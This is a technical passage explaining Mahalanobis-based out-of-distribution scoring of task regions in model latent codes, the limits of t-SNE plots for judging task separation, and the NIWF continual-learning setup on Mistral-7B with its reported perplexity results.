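where $d_k$ is the distance from task $k$, computed with the shared covariance matrix, and $d_0$ is the distance from a single background Gaussian fitted to all the training examples together. An input scores as unusual if it is farther from the task than its distance from the background would suggest. Apart from a constant, $-\tfrac12 r_k$ is the log of the ratio between the two Gaussian densities. The constant is the same for every task only because they share a covariance matrix.

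Ren and colleagues studied outsiders that resemble the training data. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and used CIFAR-10 images as the outsiders. The outsiders lay farther out than the insiders along the 120 directions with the largest variance, but not along the rest, which added large, uninformative amounts to every image's distance. Subtracting the background distance removed nearly all of this excess, and the AUROC rose from 75 to 81 percent.

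This seems to contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found the useful information in the low-variance directions, but the directions worth keeping depend on which out-of-distribution images are being detected. House numbers look unlike anything in CIFAR-10, whereas CIFAR-100 images have much the same style as those in CIFAR-10.

When there are far fewer tasks than coordinates, subtracting the background distance makes the score ignore most directions. The background covariance equals the shared covariance plus the scatter of the task means. After whitening with the shared covariance, the two Gaussians therefore differ only along directions in which the task means differ, and $K$ tasks have at most $K-1$ of those. Along every other direction, the contributions to the two distances are equal and cancel. With two tasks and 64 coordinates, the relative distance uses only the direction LDA finds,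 so an input can be arbitrarily far from the task means along the other 63 without changing the score. With only one task, the score is always zero unless the background comes from other text.

ResNet-50 appears to show this drawback. ImageNet's 1,000 classes occupy at most 999 of the network's 2,048 directions. In Müller and Hein's tests, the relative distance lowered ResNet-50's FPR95 from 75.5 to 64.6 percent on outsiders similar to ImageNet, but raised it from 32.2 to 61.2 percent on very different ones.

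The results most relevant to frozen language models come from Ren and colleagues, who tested BERT, a text network, with and without further training. They used the distances to separate chatbot requests with known intents from requests with other intents. Without further training, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 75.5 percent and the relative distance reached 92.0 percent. After training on the known intents, the plain distance reached 97.9 percent and the relative distance 97.6 percent. Subtracting a background therefore seems most useful when training has not already arranged the codes by task.

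Adjusting the covariance matrix can also help detect similar outsiders. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) did this for a small image classifier and raised the average AUROC over four such tests from 68.8 to 79.8 percent. The adjustment also improved detection with a relative distance.

### How the scores rank

Müller and Hein report these average FPR95 figures for their 44 models. The ViM detector, described earlier, combines a residual with the classifier's outputs.

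| Score | NINCO | Five outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis, codes divided by length | 42.9% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, codes divided by length | 43.2% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 54.9% | 41.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.5% | 48.9% |

Once the codes have length 1, subtracting a background gives no further benefit on average.

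*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* supports dividing codes by their length for large classifiers. It paired 47 ImageNet models with eight outside collections and compared 21 scores, which did not include the relative distance. Mahalanobis distance on codes normalized this way was the best score in 34 percent of the pairings, more often than any other, while the plain distance was best in 6 percent. On smaller image collections, the normalized distance beat the plain one in 93 percent of comparisons on one convolutional network and 61 percent on a vision transformer, but it was rarely among the best scores.

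The ranking depended on the network, the outsiders and a property called neural collapse. In a strongly collapsed network, the codes of each class shrink toward their mean, the means spread out evenly, and the weights of the output layer line up with the means. The convolutional networks were strongly collapsed. Scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best in these networks on similar outsiders, and scores based on class means or decision boundaries became more competitive as the outsiders grew more different. The vision transformers were much less collapsed, and scores based on reconstruction or residuals were strong in them.

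The study examined whether measurements of collapse are enough to pick a detector without testing any outsiders. It used one convolutional network to learn which scores suited which measurements, then recommended a shortlist for another. The shortfall between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55 to 80 percent smaller than for any fixed choice. On the ImageNet models, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. For a language model, which may have no classes, an operator would still have to test the scores on real outsiders.

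### Clumps and uneven spread

A task can be far from Gaussian even if its codes have no unusual lengths. Suppose that half of the code prompts ask for Python and half for SQL, and that on one coordinate the two halves have means of +5 and −5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to all the prompts has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.1. A threshold that admits 95 percent of the prompts accepts values from about −6.6 to 6.6. This range includes 0, where the Gaussian's density is highest but there are almost no prompts.

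A mixture of Gaussians handles this case with the density

$$p(z) = \sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(z) ,$$

where each $p_j$ is a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance matrix and $\pi_j$ is its share of the task. The region becomes the set of points whose density exceeds a threshold. In the example, it consists of two intervals, from 3 to 7 and from −7 to −3, with a total width of about 8 instead of 13. The cost is more parameters. By the earlier rule of thumb, a 64-dimensional Gaussian needs about 1,390 examples, so 4,000 prompts can support two clumps but not ten. Müller and Hein write that nobody has yet made mixtures work well for detection on existing ImageNet classifiers.

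Uneven spread is harder to see than clumps. Codes averaged over few tokens tend to scatter more widely than codes averaged over many. For example, a task might have equal numbers of short and long prompts, with the same mean for both but seven times the variance for the short prompts in each of 64 coordinates. The fitted Gaussian's variance falls between the two and suits neither group. Squared distances average 112 for the short prompts and 16 for the long ones, and hardly any prompt is near the expected 64. The chi-square limit of 83.7 excludes about 47 percent of the task's prompts, nearly all of them short. An empirical threshold restores the overall exclusion rate of 5 percent, but it has to rise to 138, so the region extends almost three times as far from the mean as a typical long prompt. Separate regions for short and long prompts would avoid both the excess exclusions and the oversized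 region.

### When averaging erases the difference

A perfect Gaussian fit doesn't guarantee a useful region either. In the toy example by Hofmann and colleagues, where pairs of tokens cancel out, the averaged codes of ordinary and odd texts are both exactly Gaussian, with the same mean and covariance matrix. The ordinary codes would pass every check on their shape, but the region would be useless for telling the two kinds of text apart.

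Their method, AP-OOD, works on the tokens before they are averaged. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions, and in each direction $w$ the ordinary version compares the plain average of a text's tokens with the average for the task. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with

$$\bar h_w = \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top h_t}}{\sum_s e^{\beta\, w^\top h_s}} ,$$

so tokens that point along $w$ count for more. It learns the directions from ordinary texts. If $\beta = 0$, all the weights are equal, and with as many directions as coordinates the method can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance.

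Suppose $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. An ordinary text has tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose projections onto $w$ are 2 and −2. The token at (1, 1) receives 98 percent of the weight, so the weighted projection is 1.93. An odd text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which both project to 0, so its weighted projection is 0 and the two kinds of text are now easy to tell apart.

On the summarization model described earlier, AP-OOD had a mean AUROC of 98.9 percent across four outside sources, compared with 88.4 percent for the Mahalanobis distance on averaged codes. This is good evidence that averaging the codes had hidden a real difference, though AP-OOD also learns its directions, which may explain some of the gain.

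### Tasks along a line or curve

Separate ellipsoids suit tasks that differ in kind, but some tasks differ by degree. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) trained small two-layer transformers on families of such tasks. In the add-$k$ family, the model received pairs like "5, 9" and "3, 7" and had to infer that it should add 4 to the next number. For each value of $k$, the researchers averaged the output of the second attention layer over 200 sequences. They then used PCA to compare the averages for 4, 8 or 16 values of $k$.

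The averages lay on a straight line, in order of $k$, and the first principal component accounted for more than 99.9 percent of the variance among them. Blending the averages for the smallest and largest $k$ shifted the model's answers toward those for intermediate values.

In another family, the model had to continue a path around a circle with a radius between 1 and 4. The averages for 24 radii lay along a smooth curve, again in order of radius. Two principal components accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the variance, depending on how many radii the model had trained on.

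An analyst could draw one ellipsoid for each radius or one for the whole family. With separate ellipsoids, an input with a radius between two of them might fall in both regions or in neither, depending on the spacing. A single ellipsoid works well if the family lies along a line, because an ellipsoid can be long and thin, but it works badly for a curve. In the extreme case of tasks spaced evenly around a closed circle, any ellipsoid that covers the circle also covers its empty center. Every task has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.41 from the mean, while the center has a distance of 0.

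A better description would give the position along the curve and the scatter around it. These were small models trained on nothing else, so we can't tell from them whether large language models arrange everyday tasks this way.

### Checking a region

A histogram of code lengths is a quick first check. The analyst fits a mean and covariance matrix to the task's latent codes, draws several thousand artificial codes from that Gaussian, and plots the lengths of both sets on the same histogram. This doesn't require inverting the covariance matrix, so it works even with 4,096 numbers per code and fewer examples than that. Simulation is better than checking whether the lengths are nearly constant, because lengths can vary a good deal even in a true Gaussian if a few directions hold most of the variance.

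A quantile plot of the squared distances tests all the latent directions together. The analyst sorts the squared distances of held-out examples and plots them against the chi-square values for the same percentiles. With 64 coordinates, the median should be about 63, the 95th percentile 84 and the 99.9th percentile 105. A line that bends upward at the right end indicates heavy tails. But a covariance matrix estimated from too few examples raises the distances even if the task is Gaussian, so the plot is reliable only if the matrix was fitted to enough data. Plots along single directions can help find the cause of a mismatch. The leading and trailing principal components are more informative for this than random directions, which mix many coordinates and tend to look Gaussian whatever the data.

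The chi-square limits can be used to test whether a task's latent codes are close to Gaussian. If they are Gaussian and the covariance matrix is well estimated, about 200 of 400 held-out examples should lie beyond the median limit, 20 beyond the 95 percent limit and 4 beyond the 99 percent limit. Held-out coverage, the share of new task examples that a region admits, can't be used to test the fit at a conformal threshold, because the expected coverage there is correct whatever the shape of the distribution.

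The analyst should also count how many inputs are excluded from each group, such as short prompts or prompts in one language. Müller and Hein set a threshold that admitted 95 percent of the ImageNet test images. With the plain distance on SwinV2-B, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes. Dividing each feature vector by its length raised the number of classes to 728, so the errors were more evenly spread but still concentrated in some classes.

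The remaining check is to compare the single Gaussian with a more flexible method. This could be a mixture of Gaussians, or a score based on an input's distance from its nearest neighbours among the stored examples, which assumes no particular shape. For a fair comparison, each method's threshold should admit the same share of held-out task examples, and the test should use the kind of inputs from outside the task that the operator expects. In the summarization tests by Hofmann and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on codes from the input text, with an average AUROC of 88.4 percent versus 80.4. Nearest neighbours did better on codes from the generated summaries, with 88.5 percent versus 86.0.

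A closer fit to the task's examples doesn't guarantee better detection. Ren and colleagues replaced their Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a neural network that can learn much more complicated densities. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this raised the plain score's AUROC from 74.9 to 76.1 percent but lowered the relative score's AUROC from 81.0 to 78.3 percent.

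## What can a t-SNE plot show about separation between tasks?

A t-SNE plot can show that examples of the same task tend to be near neighbours. Because of the way t-SNE places points, the plot can't show how far apart two tasks are, and it is a poor guide to whether an input lies inside a task's region.

### How t-SNE places points

Van der Maaten and Hinton's t-SNE (*Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, 2008) positions all the points jointly so that near neighbours in the original space stay near neighbours on the plane, whereas PCA computes each point's position from that point's own coordinates.

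The method first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For a point $x_i$, every other point $x_j$ receives the probability

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{l\ne i} e^{-\|x_i-x_l\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}} .$$

The probabilities are high for nearby points and almost zero for distant ones. Each point has its own width $\sigma_i$, which determines how quickly the probabilities fall with distance.

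The user controls these widths through the t-SNE perplexity,

$$2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j} p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i} .$$

The perplexity of a point in t-SNE is its effective number of neighbours. For example, a point whose probability is spread equally over 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The user picks one perplexity for the whole plot, and the algorithm finds the width $\sigma_i$ that gives each point that value. Points in dense clouds get smaller widths than isolated points. The algorithm then averages the two conditional probabilities for each pair and divides by the number of points $n$, which gives $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

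On the plane, where the points have positions $y_i$, the similarity of a pair is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{l\ne s}(1+\|y_l-y_s\|^2)^{-1}} .$$

This function falls much more slowly with distance than a Gaussian. $e^{-d^2/2}$ drops to a hundredth of its maximum at $d = 3.0$, while $1/(1+d^2)$ doesn't drop that far until $d = 9.9$. Points that are moderately far apart in the original space can therefore be very far apart on the plane.

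The slow fall is meant to solve what van der Maaten and Hinton called the crowding problem. In 64 dimensions, 65 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) gives an example with ten Gaussian clusters in ten dimensions, every pair equally far apart. PCA made the clusters overlap. t-SNE separated them but placed some in a ring around the others, so some pairs looked closer together than others, although all were equally far apart in the data.

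The last step is to move the points until the two sets of similarities match as well as possible. The mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_{i\ne j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} ,$$

and the algorithm reduces it by small steps. Its slope with respect to one point's position is

$$4\sum_{j\ne i}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2} .$$

Each step moves the point down this slope, so two points move closer together if they are less similar on the plane than in the original space, and farther apart if they are more similar. In the early steps, implementations multiply every $p_{ij}$ by a constant such as 12. This early exaggeration strengthens the attraction and gathers the points into tight clumps that can move easily. Coda and colleagues warn that running this stage too long can create false clusters if the data are only weakly clustered.

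The mismatch has many local minima, and different random starting positions can lead to different plots of the same data.

### When separated tasks do appear separated

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE displays sufficiently distinct clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied the early exaggeration stage. They assumed that any two points in the same cluster have at least a certain neighbour probability and that all points start in a very small square. With suitable settings, each cluster on the plane then shrinks exponentially fast to a small ball, whose size depends on the neighbour probabilities between points in different clusters.

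This result doesn't strictly rule out two clusters shrinking to the same place, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider that extremely unlikely with a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed the gap by tracking the center of each cluster as well as its size. They call a cluster fully visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the plot as either is from any point outside the cluster. They then require two things of the original data:

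- Within a cluster, squared distances are nearly equal. None is below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51 percent of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$.
- Between clusters, every squared distance is at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger cluster's $b$.

If no cluster is too small, t-SNE with early exaggeration makes every cluster fully visible with high probability. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 8,000 prompts, this result would require points from different tasks to be about 1.4 times as far apart as points from the same task.

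For Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions with a variance of 1 in every direction, the gap between means required for t-SNE to separate them grows like $d^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithms and constants, while the radius of each cluster grows like $d^{1/2}$. In 4,096 dimensions, $d^{1/4}$ is 8 and $d^{1/2}$ is 64. A t-SNE plot can therefore show cleanly separated clusters even when their means are much closer together than the radius of either one.

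Arora and colleagues also analyzed two Gaussians with the same mean, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. In enough dimensions, t-SNE shows nearly all of the narrow cluster as a separate group. A plot could therefore show a narrow task as separate even though nearly all of it lies inside a broad task's region. For example, in 64 dimensions, a typical point of a narrow task with a standard deviation of 1 lies 8 from the shared mean. If the broad task's standard deviation is 1.5, that point's Mahalanobis distance from the broad task is 5.3, well below the 95 percent limit of 9.15.

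Clusters that meet these conditions therefore appear in a t-SNE plot, but the proofs don't establish what a reader can infer from a plot that shows clusters.

### The same plot from strong and weak separation

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, studied that reverse inference. They measured separation mainly by the silhouette score. Let $a$ be a point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

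$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} ,$$

and the score of the whole dataset is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for clusters that are barely farther from each other than their own points are.

They proved that for any clustered dataset, there is another with a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots. The reason is a simple cancellation. Suppose that someone adds a constant $C$ to the squared distance between every pair of points. Each term in the neighbour probability is then multiplied by the same factor:

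$$\frac{e^{-(\|x_i-x_j\|^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_l e^{-(\|x_i-x_l\|^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_l e^{-\|x_i-x_l\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i} .$$

The probabilities don't change, so the same widths give the chosen t-SNE perplexity. The algorithm produces the same plot if it starts from the same positions.

Take two tasks where all within-task distances are 1 and all between-task distances are 2. The silhouette score is $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. Adding 100 to every squared distance turns 1 into 101 and 4 into 104. The distances are now 10.05 and 10.20, and the score is

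$$\frac{10.20-10.05}{10.20} \approx 0.015 .$$

A t-SNE plot can be identical whether points from different tasks are twice as far apart as points from the same task or only 1.5 percent farther apart.

One way to add the constant is to give each point its own new dimension and move the point by $\sqrt{C/2}$ along it. Any two points then differ in two of the new dimensions, which together add $C$ to their squared distance. This takes about as many dimensions as there are points. It may take 3,999 for 4,000 prompts, so 64 latent coordinates are generally too few for the exact counterexample. The theorem proves that a plot can mislead in this way, but it doesn't establish how often real plots do.

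Something close to the construction happens naturally in high dimensions, because independent noise in many coordinates adds almost the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussians in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became nearly uniform, but the t-SNE plot looked much the same. Many analysts run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation. When Bergam and colleagues tested this, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

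However, the silhouette score can fall without the tasks becoming less separable. The construction keeps the original coordinates, so a direction that separated the two tasks before still separates them, with the same gap and scatter. LDA would still find that direction, whereas the silhouette score combines all directions into one distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring a constant may help t-SNE filter out noise. Their result shows that the ratio of between-task to within-task distances can't be read from a plot, but it doesn't show that the tasks on such a plot are inseparable.

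### Unstable plots and hidden outliers

Bergam and colleagues also proved that for any two plots t-SNE can produce, and any tolerance, however small, there are two datasets that produce those plots and whose squared distances all agree to within that tolerance. In their demonstration with 200 equidistant points, changing the squared distances by at most 1 percent produced strikingly different plots. When all distances are nearly equal, t-SNE still has to find the chosen number of effective neighbours for every point, so it magnifies the small differences between them.

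Adding a single point can destroy the clusters in a t-SNE plot. In one experiment, t-SNE showed two clear clusters for 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions. The clusters disappeared after one point was added at the overall mean, where high-dimensional data have hardly any examples. This point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled both clusters toward itself. The effect also appeared with text, where adding 220 such points to 2,225 BBC news articles encoded by RoBERTa halved the plot's silhouette score for the five news topics.

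t-SNE also tends to hide far outliers. For every point $i$, the probabilities $p_{j|i}$ add up to 1, even if the point is a thousand times farther away than any other. The algorithm widens $\sigma_i$ until the outlier has its full number of effective neighbours, then places it near some of them. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a finished plot of many points, the gap between a single point and the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, or 3.3 plot units if the rest is narrower than 1 unit. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary ones.

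If a prompt is out-of-region, meaning its latent coordinates are far from every known task, t-SNE will probably still place it at the edge of a task's cluster, or even inside it. So a plot where every dot falls within some cluster is not evidence that all the inputs belong to known tasks.

Inputs that lie between two tasks can also be hard to see. In human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one ancestry cluster instead of between the two (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*). In the same paper, t-SNE split a continuous course of cell development into separate clusters. Similarly, a prompt that mixes writing with coding could land in one task's cluster, and tasks that differ by degree, such as the add-$k$ family in the previous section, could look like separate kinds.

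### Why a region's ellipse has no place on the plot

A task region can be projected onto a plot of two linear coordinates, but not onto a t-SNE plot. t-SNE assigns a position to each point it was given, but it produces no function that converts 64 latent coordinates into a position on the plane. Most of the region's boundary contains no data points, so t-SNE assigns it no position. To place a new prompt on the plot, the analyst has to run the algorithm again, which may move every other point.

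Gisbrecht, Schulz and Hammer developed kernel t-SNE, which provides a function for placing new points. An analyst could use it to trace where the region's boundary falls in the plot, but because the function is nonlinear, the result would not generally be an ellipse. It could be torn or folded, and points from outside the region could land inside it.

t-SNE also removes most of the information about spread that a Mahalanobis distance needs, because it normally starts from Euclidean distances and gives each point a different width $\sigma_i$. A compact task and a diffuse one may therefore appear the same size. A 95 percent ellipse from a Gaussian fitted to the plotted points, as in Chaudhry's figure, describes only how the points are arranged in the plot, so points inside it may lie outside the task's region in latent space, and vice versa.

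A better way to combine a t-SNE plot with a Mahalanobis threshold is to compute each point's distance in the latent coordinates, then colour its dot by whether that distance is within the threshold. The colours then show correctly which points are inside the threshold, even where t-SNE has distorted their positions.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

The value of t-SNE plots is disputed in biology, where researchers use t-SNE and the related method UMAP to display which genes are active in thousands of cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that such plots do more harm than good, even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7, a value that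 corresponds to about 14 shared neighbours out of 30. The plots also poorly preserved the ranking of which cell types were closest to which, with correlations of 0.4 or less. Changing the t-SNE perplexity moved cell types around and merged some that were distinct.

"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" describes a network trained to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant, to show how little the shapes in such plots mean. By the paper's measures, the elephant plot preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

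Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these measurements but objected that the measurements test only whether a plot preserves distances, which t-SNE isn't designed to do. They instead checked whether a cell's neighbours on the plot were of the same type. Predicting a cell's type from those neighbours was over 90 percent accurate on all three datasets for t-SNE and UMAP, but below 62 percent for the elephant and for two principal components. The cell-type labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favoured methods that produce clusters. They therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

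The elephant argument therefore fails to show that t-SNE plots are arbitrary, but Chari and Pachter's measurements are still evidence against reading distances from the plots. Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores on the plots than in the original data. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a bad guide to cell types. The higher scores also mean that the plots made the types look much better separated than the original distances did, as Bergam and colleagues would predict.

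In practice, the papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lause and colleagues endorse t-SNE for forming hypotheses, but say that any insight then needs checking in the original data by other means. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, recommend the same and advise against running any further computation on two-dimensional plots. This seems right for work on task regions. A plot is useful for finding mislabelled prompts, duplicates or an unexpected subgroup, but evidence that tasks are separated has to come from other analyses.

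### Three tasks in GPT-2

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, paired t-SNE plots with a test in the original space. They used three versions of the language model GPT-2, which from smallest to largest were distilgpt2, gpt2 and gpt2-medium. The three tasks were sentiment classification, addition and factual questions. For each prompt, they averaged the final layer's hidden states over the tokens. They then trained a logistic regression classifier, which separates tasks with flat boundaries, and averaged its accuracy over ten random splits into training and test prompts.

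| Model | Classifier accuracy | Description of the t-SNE plot |
|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 67% | Partial overlap |
| gpt2 | 60% | Clusters begin to separate, with mixing at the edges |
| gpt2-medium | 73% | Well-separated clusters |

Raja and Vats write that models with more distinct clusters had higher accuracy. But of the two smaller models, gpt2 had the cleaner plot and the lower accuracy. With only three models, even a perfect match between cluster separation and accuracy would have been weak evidence of a link.

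Another of their plots shows four tasks, with grammar correction and plurals in place of factual questions, and uses a t-SNE perplexity of 5 instead of 3. The appendix describes distilgpt2's clusters in this plot as generally compact and well separated, while gpt2-medium shows smooth transitions between tasks. The main text uses the plot to argue that a more capable model need not have more distinct clusters. The two plots don't strictly conflict, because the tasks and the perplexity both changed, but they support different conclusions about the same model.

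The classifier results are more useful because they come from test prompts and use the full hidden states. If the three tasks were equally common, guessing would give 33 percent, so the final layer of all three models contains some information about the task. Even so, 60 to 73 percent is oddly low, because the digits alone should nearly be enough to tell sums from film reviews. The paper doesn't state the number of prompts, but a t-SNE perplexity of 3 suggests there were few. A small sample would explain the low accuracy and could also explain the 7-point difference between distilgpt2 and gpt2.

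### How to check a plot

The easiest way to check whether a gap is an artefact is to rerun t-SNE with several random starts and several perplexities, such as 5, 30 and 100, and publish all the plots. Many implementations start from a PCA layout, which makes the plots agree more than they otherwise would, so this check needs random starts. A gap that appears in only some of the plots is probably an artefact. Even a gap that appears in all of them doesn't measure separation, because adding the same constant to all the original squared distances between points leaves the plots unchanged at every setting.

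The next check is to plot artificial data that have no clusters, using the same t-SNE settings. The analyst can draw as many points as there are in the real data from a single Gaussian with the mean and covariance matrix of all the latent coordinates pooled, or shuffle each coordinate separately across the prompts, which keeps the values of every coordinate but breaks the links between them. If the artificial data form islands as clear as the real ones, the real islands are not evidence of separate tasks. Shuffling the task labels instead would change only the colours of the dots, because t-SNE doesn't use the labels. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) presents a tool for finding unreliable parts of a plot, which can also help choose the settings, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) presents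 one for inspecting where distances are distorted.

The most important check is to measure separation in the latent coordinates themselves, on held-out prompts, and the choice of measure depends on the question. Suppose that two tasks are Gaussian in 64 coordinates, with a variance of 1 in every direction and means 6 apart. If there are 4,000 prompts per task, then on average well under one of a prompt's 30 nearest neighbours comes from the other task, so a t-SNE plot would very likely show two clean islands. Other measures give quite different impressions:

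- The silhouette score is only about 0.12, because typical distances are 11.3 within a task and 12.8 between tasks.
- A flat boundary halfway between the means puts about 1 prompt in 740 on the wrong side.
- A region that admits 95 percent of one task also admits about 16 percent of the other, since a typical prompt from the other task has a Mahalanobis distance of 10 and the limit is 9.15.

A system that only has to choose between these two tasks would make almost no mistakes, but one that relies on one task's region to keep out the other would wrongly admit about one in six of the other task's prompts, and the plot would not show this. Reports should therefore include the share of the other task's held-out prompts that fall inside the region alongside the plot, as well as the t-SNE perplexity, the number of random starts and any PCA applied beforehand. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend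 leaving tick marks off the axes, since readers may use them to measure distances that have no meaning.

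## What happens when a model is trained to keep its tasks in separate regions?

Training a model to keep its tasks in separate regions may help it learn a new task without losing an old one. In the experiment behind the running example, Mistral-7B learned to write code and got no worse at following instructions. But the training method doesn't guarantee this result. Because the method pushed the two tasks apart, their separation is not evidence that the model would have separated them without that training.

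The system is called Non-Interfering Weight Fields (NIWF), and its purpose is to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier skills when a neural network trains on new data. The same weights serve many skills, so an adjustment that improves coding can worsen the answers to other prompts. Researchers have known of the problem since 1989.

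A model's performance can drop even when it still has the knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on invented biographies and then continued the training with new people only. For one choice of new people, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly declined. The collapse happened because the old representations shifted in a common direction, and subtracting that shift eliminated the collapse. A task region fitted before such a shift could exclude most of the old task's examples afterwards, even though they had kept their positions relative to one another.

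The amount of forgetting also depends on where researchers measure it. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of classification tasks. The models' outputs suggested severe forgetting, but new classifiers trained on the frozen hidden states recovered nearly all of the old tasks. Retraining only the output layer closed about three quarters of the gap between plain sequential training and training on all tasks at once. For methods that replay or distill old data, it closed 96 to 99 percent of the gap.

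Chaudhry measures forgetting at the model's outputs. This is appropriate for claims about what users will get, but it can't show how much knowledge the models that showed forgetting had actually lost.

### How NIWF selects adapters

NIWF leaves Mistral-7B's 7.24 billion weights frozen and attaches adapters to seven weight matrices in each of its 32 layers. Every matrix has its own bank of 16 adapters, which together contain about 323 million trainable weights. The system handles a prompt in four steps:

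1. It runs the prompt through the model with all 64 latent coordinates set to zero, and averages the final layer's hidden states over the tokens.
2. A small recurrent network, the coordinate module, turns this average into the prompt's latent coordinates $z$.
3. Another small network, the selector $F$, turns $z$ into 16 scores per layer, or 512 in all. In each layer, the eight adapters with the highest scores become active, with weights $w_b$ that depend on the scores and add up to 1.
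4. The prompt goes through the model again with these adapters switched on.

In the second pass, a matrix $W$ with input $x$ produces

$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{top }8} w_b\,A_bB_b\,x ,$$

where $A_b$ and $B_b$ are the two thin matrices of adapter $b$, $r = 8$ is their rank and $\alpha = 16$ is a fixed scale.

### The lock loss and the separation loss

After training on the first task, Chaudhry fits that task's region and sets the threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile. He then picks 256 anchor points $a_j$ inside the region and records the selector's output at each, $s_j = F(a_j)$.

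While the model trains on the second task, the lock loss penalizes any change in these outputs:

$$L_{\text{lock}} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{j=1}^{256}\big\|F(a_j)-s_j\big\|^2 .$$

The separation loss penalizes prompts of the new task whose coordinates fall inside the old region or too near it:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \tau+m-d(z)\big)^2\Big] ,$$

where $d(z)$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the old task, $m$ is an optional margin, and the average is over the new task's prompts. If $\tau$ is 9.15 and $m$ is zero, a code prompt at a distance of 8 adds $1.15^2$, or about 1.32, and one at a distance of 10 adds nothing.

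The model minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + 5\,L_{\text{lock}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{sep}} .$$

The paper has a fourth term, but it is constant in this experiment and so has no effect on training.

### Instructions first, then code

Chaudhry trained the system on the instruction prompts and then on the code prompts, and measured its perplexity on held-out prompts of each kind. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4.35 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among 4.35 tokens.

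| Method | Instructions, before code training | Instructions, after code training | Rise | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B without further training | 8.92 | 8.92 | 0% | 12.41 |
| Full fine-tuning, one task after the other | 3.85 | 7.14 | 85.5% | 4.12 |
| One LoRA adapter, one task after the other | 4.21 | 5.89 | 39.9% | 4.48 |
| LoRA with elastic weight consolidation | 4.21 | 5.12 | 21.6% | 4.55 |
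| A separate LoRA adapter for each task | 4.21 | 4.21 | 0% | 4.55 |
| NIWF | 4.35 | 4.35 | 0% | 4.62 |

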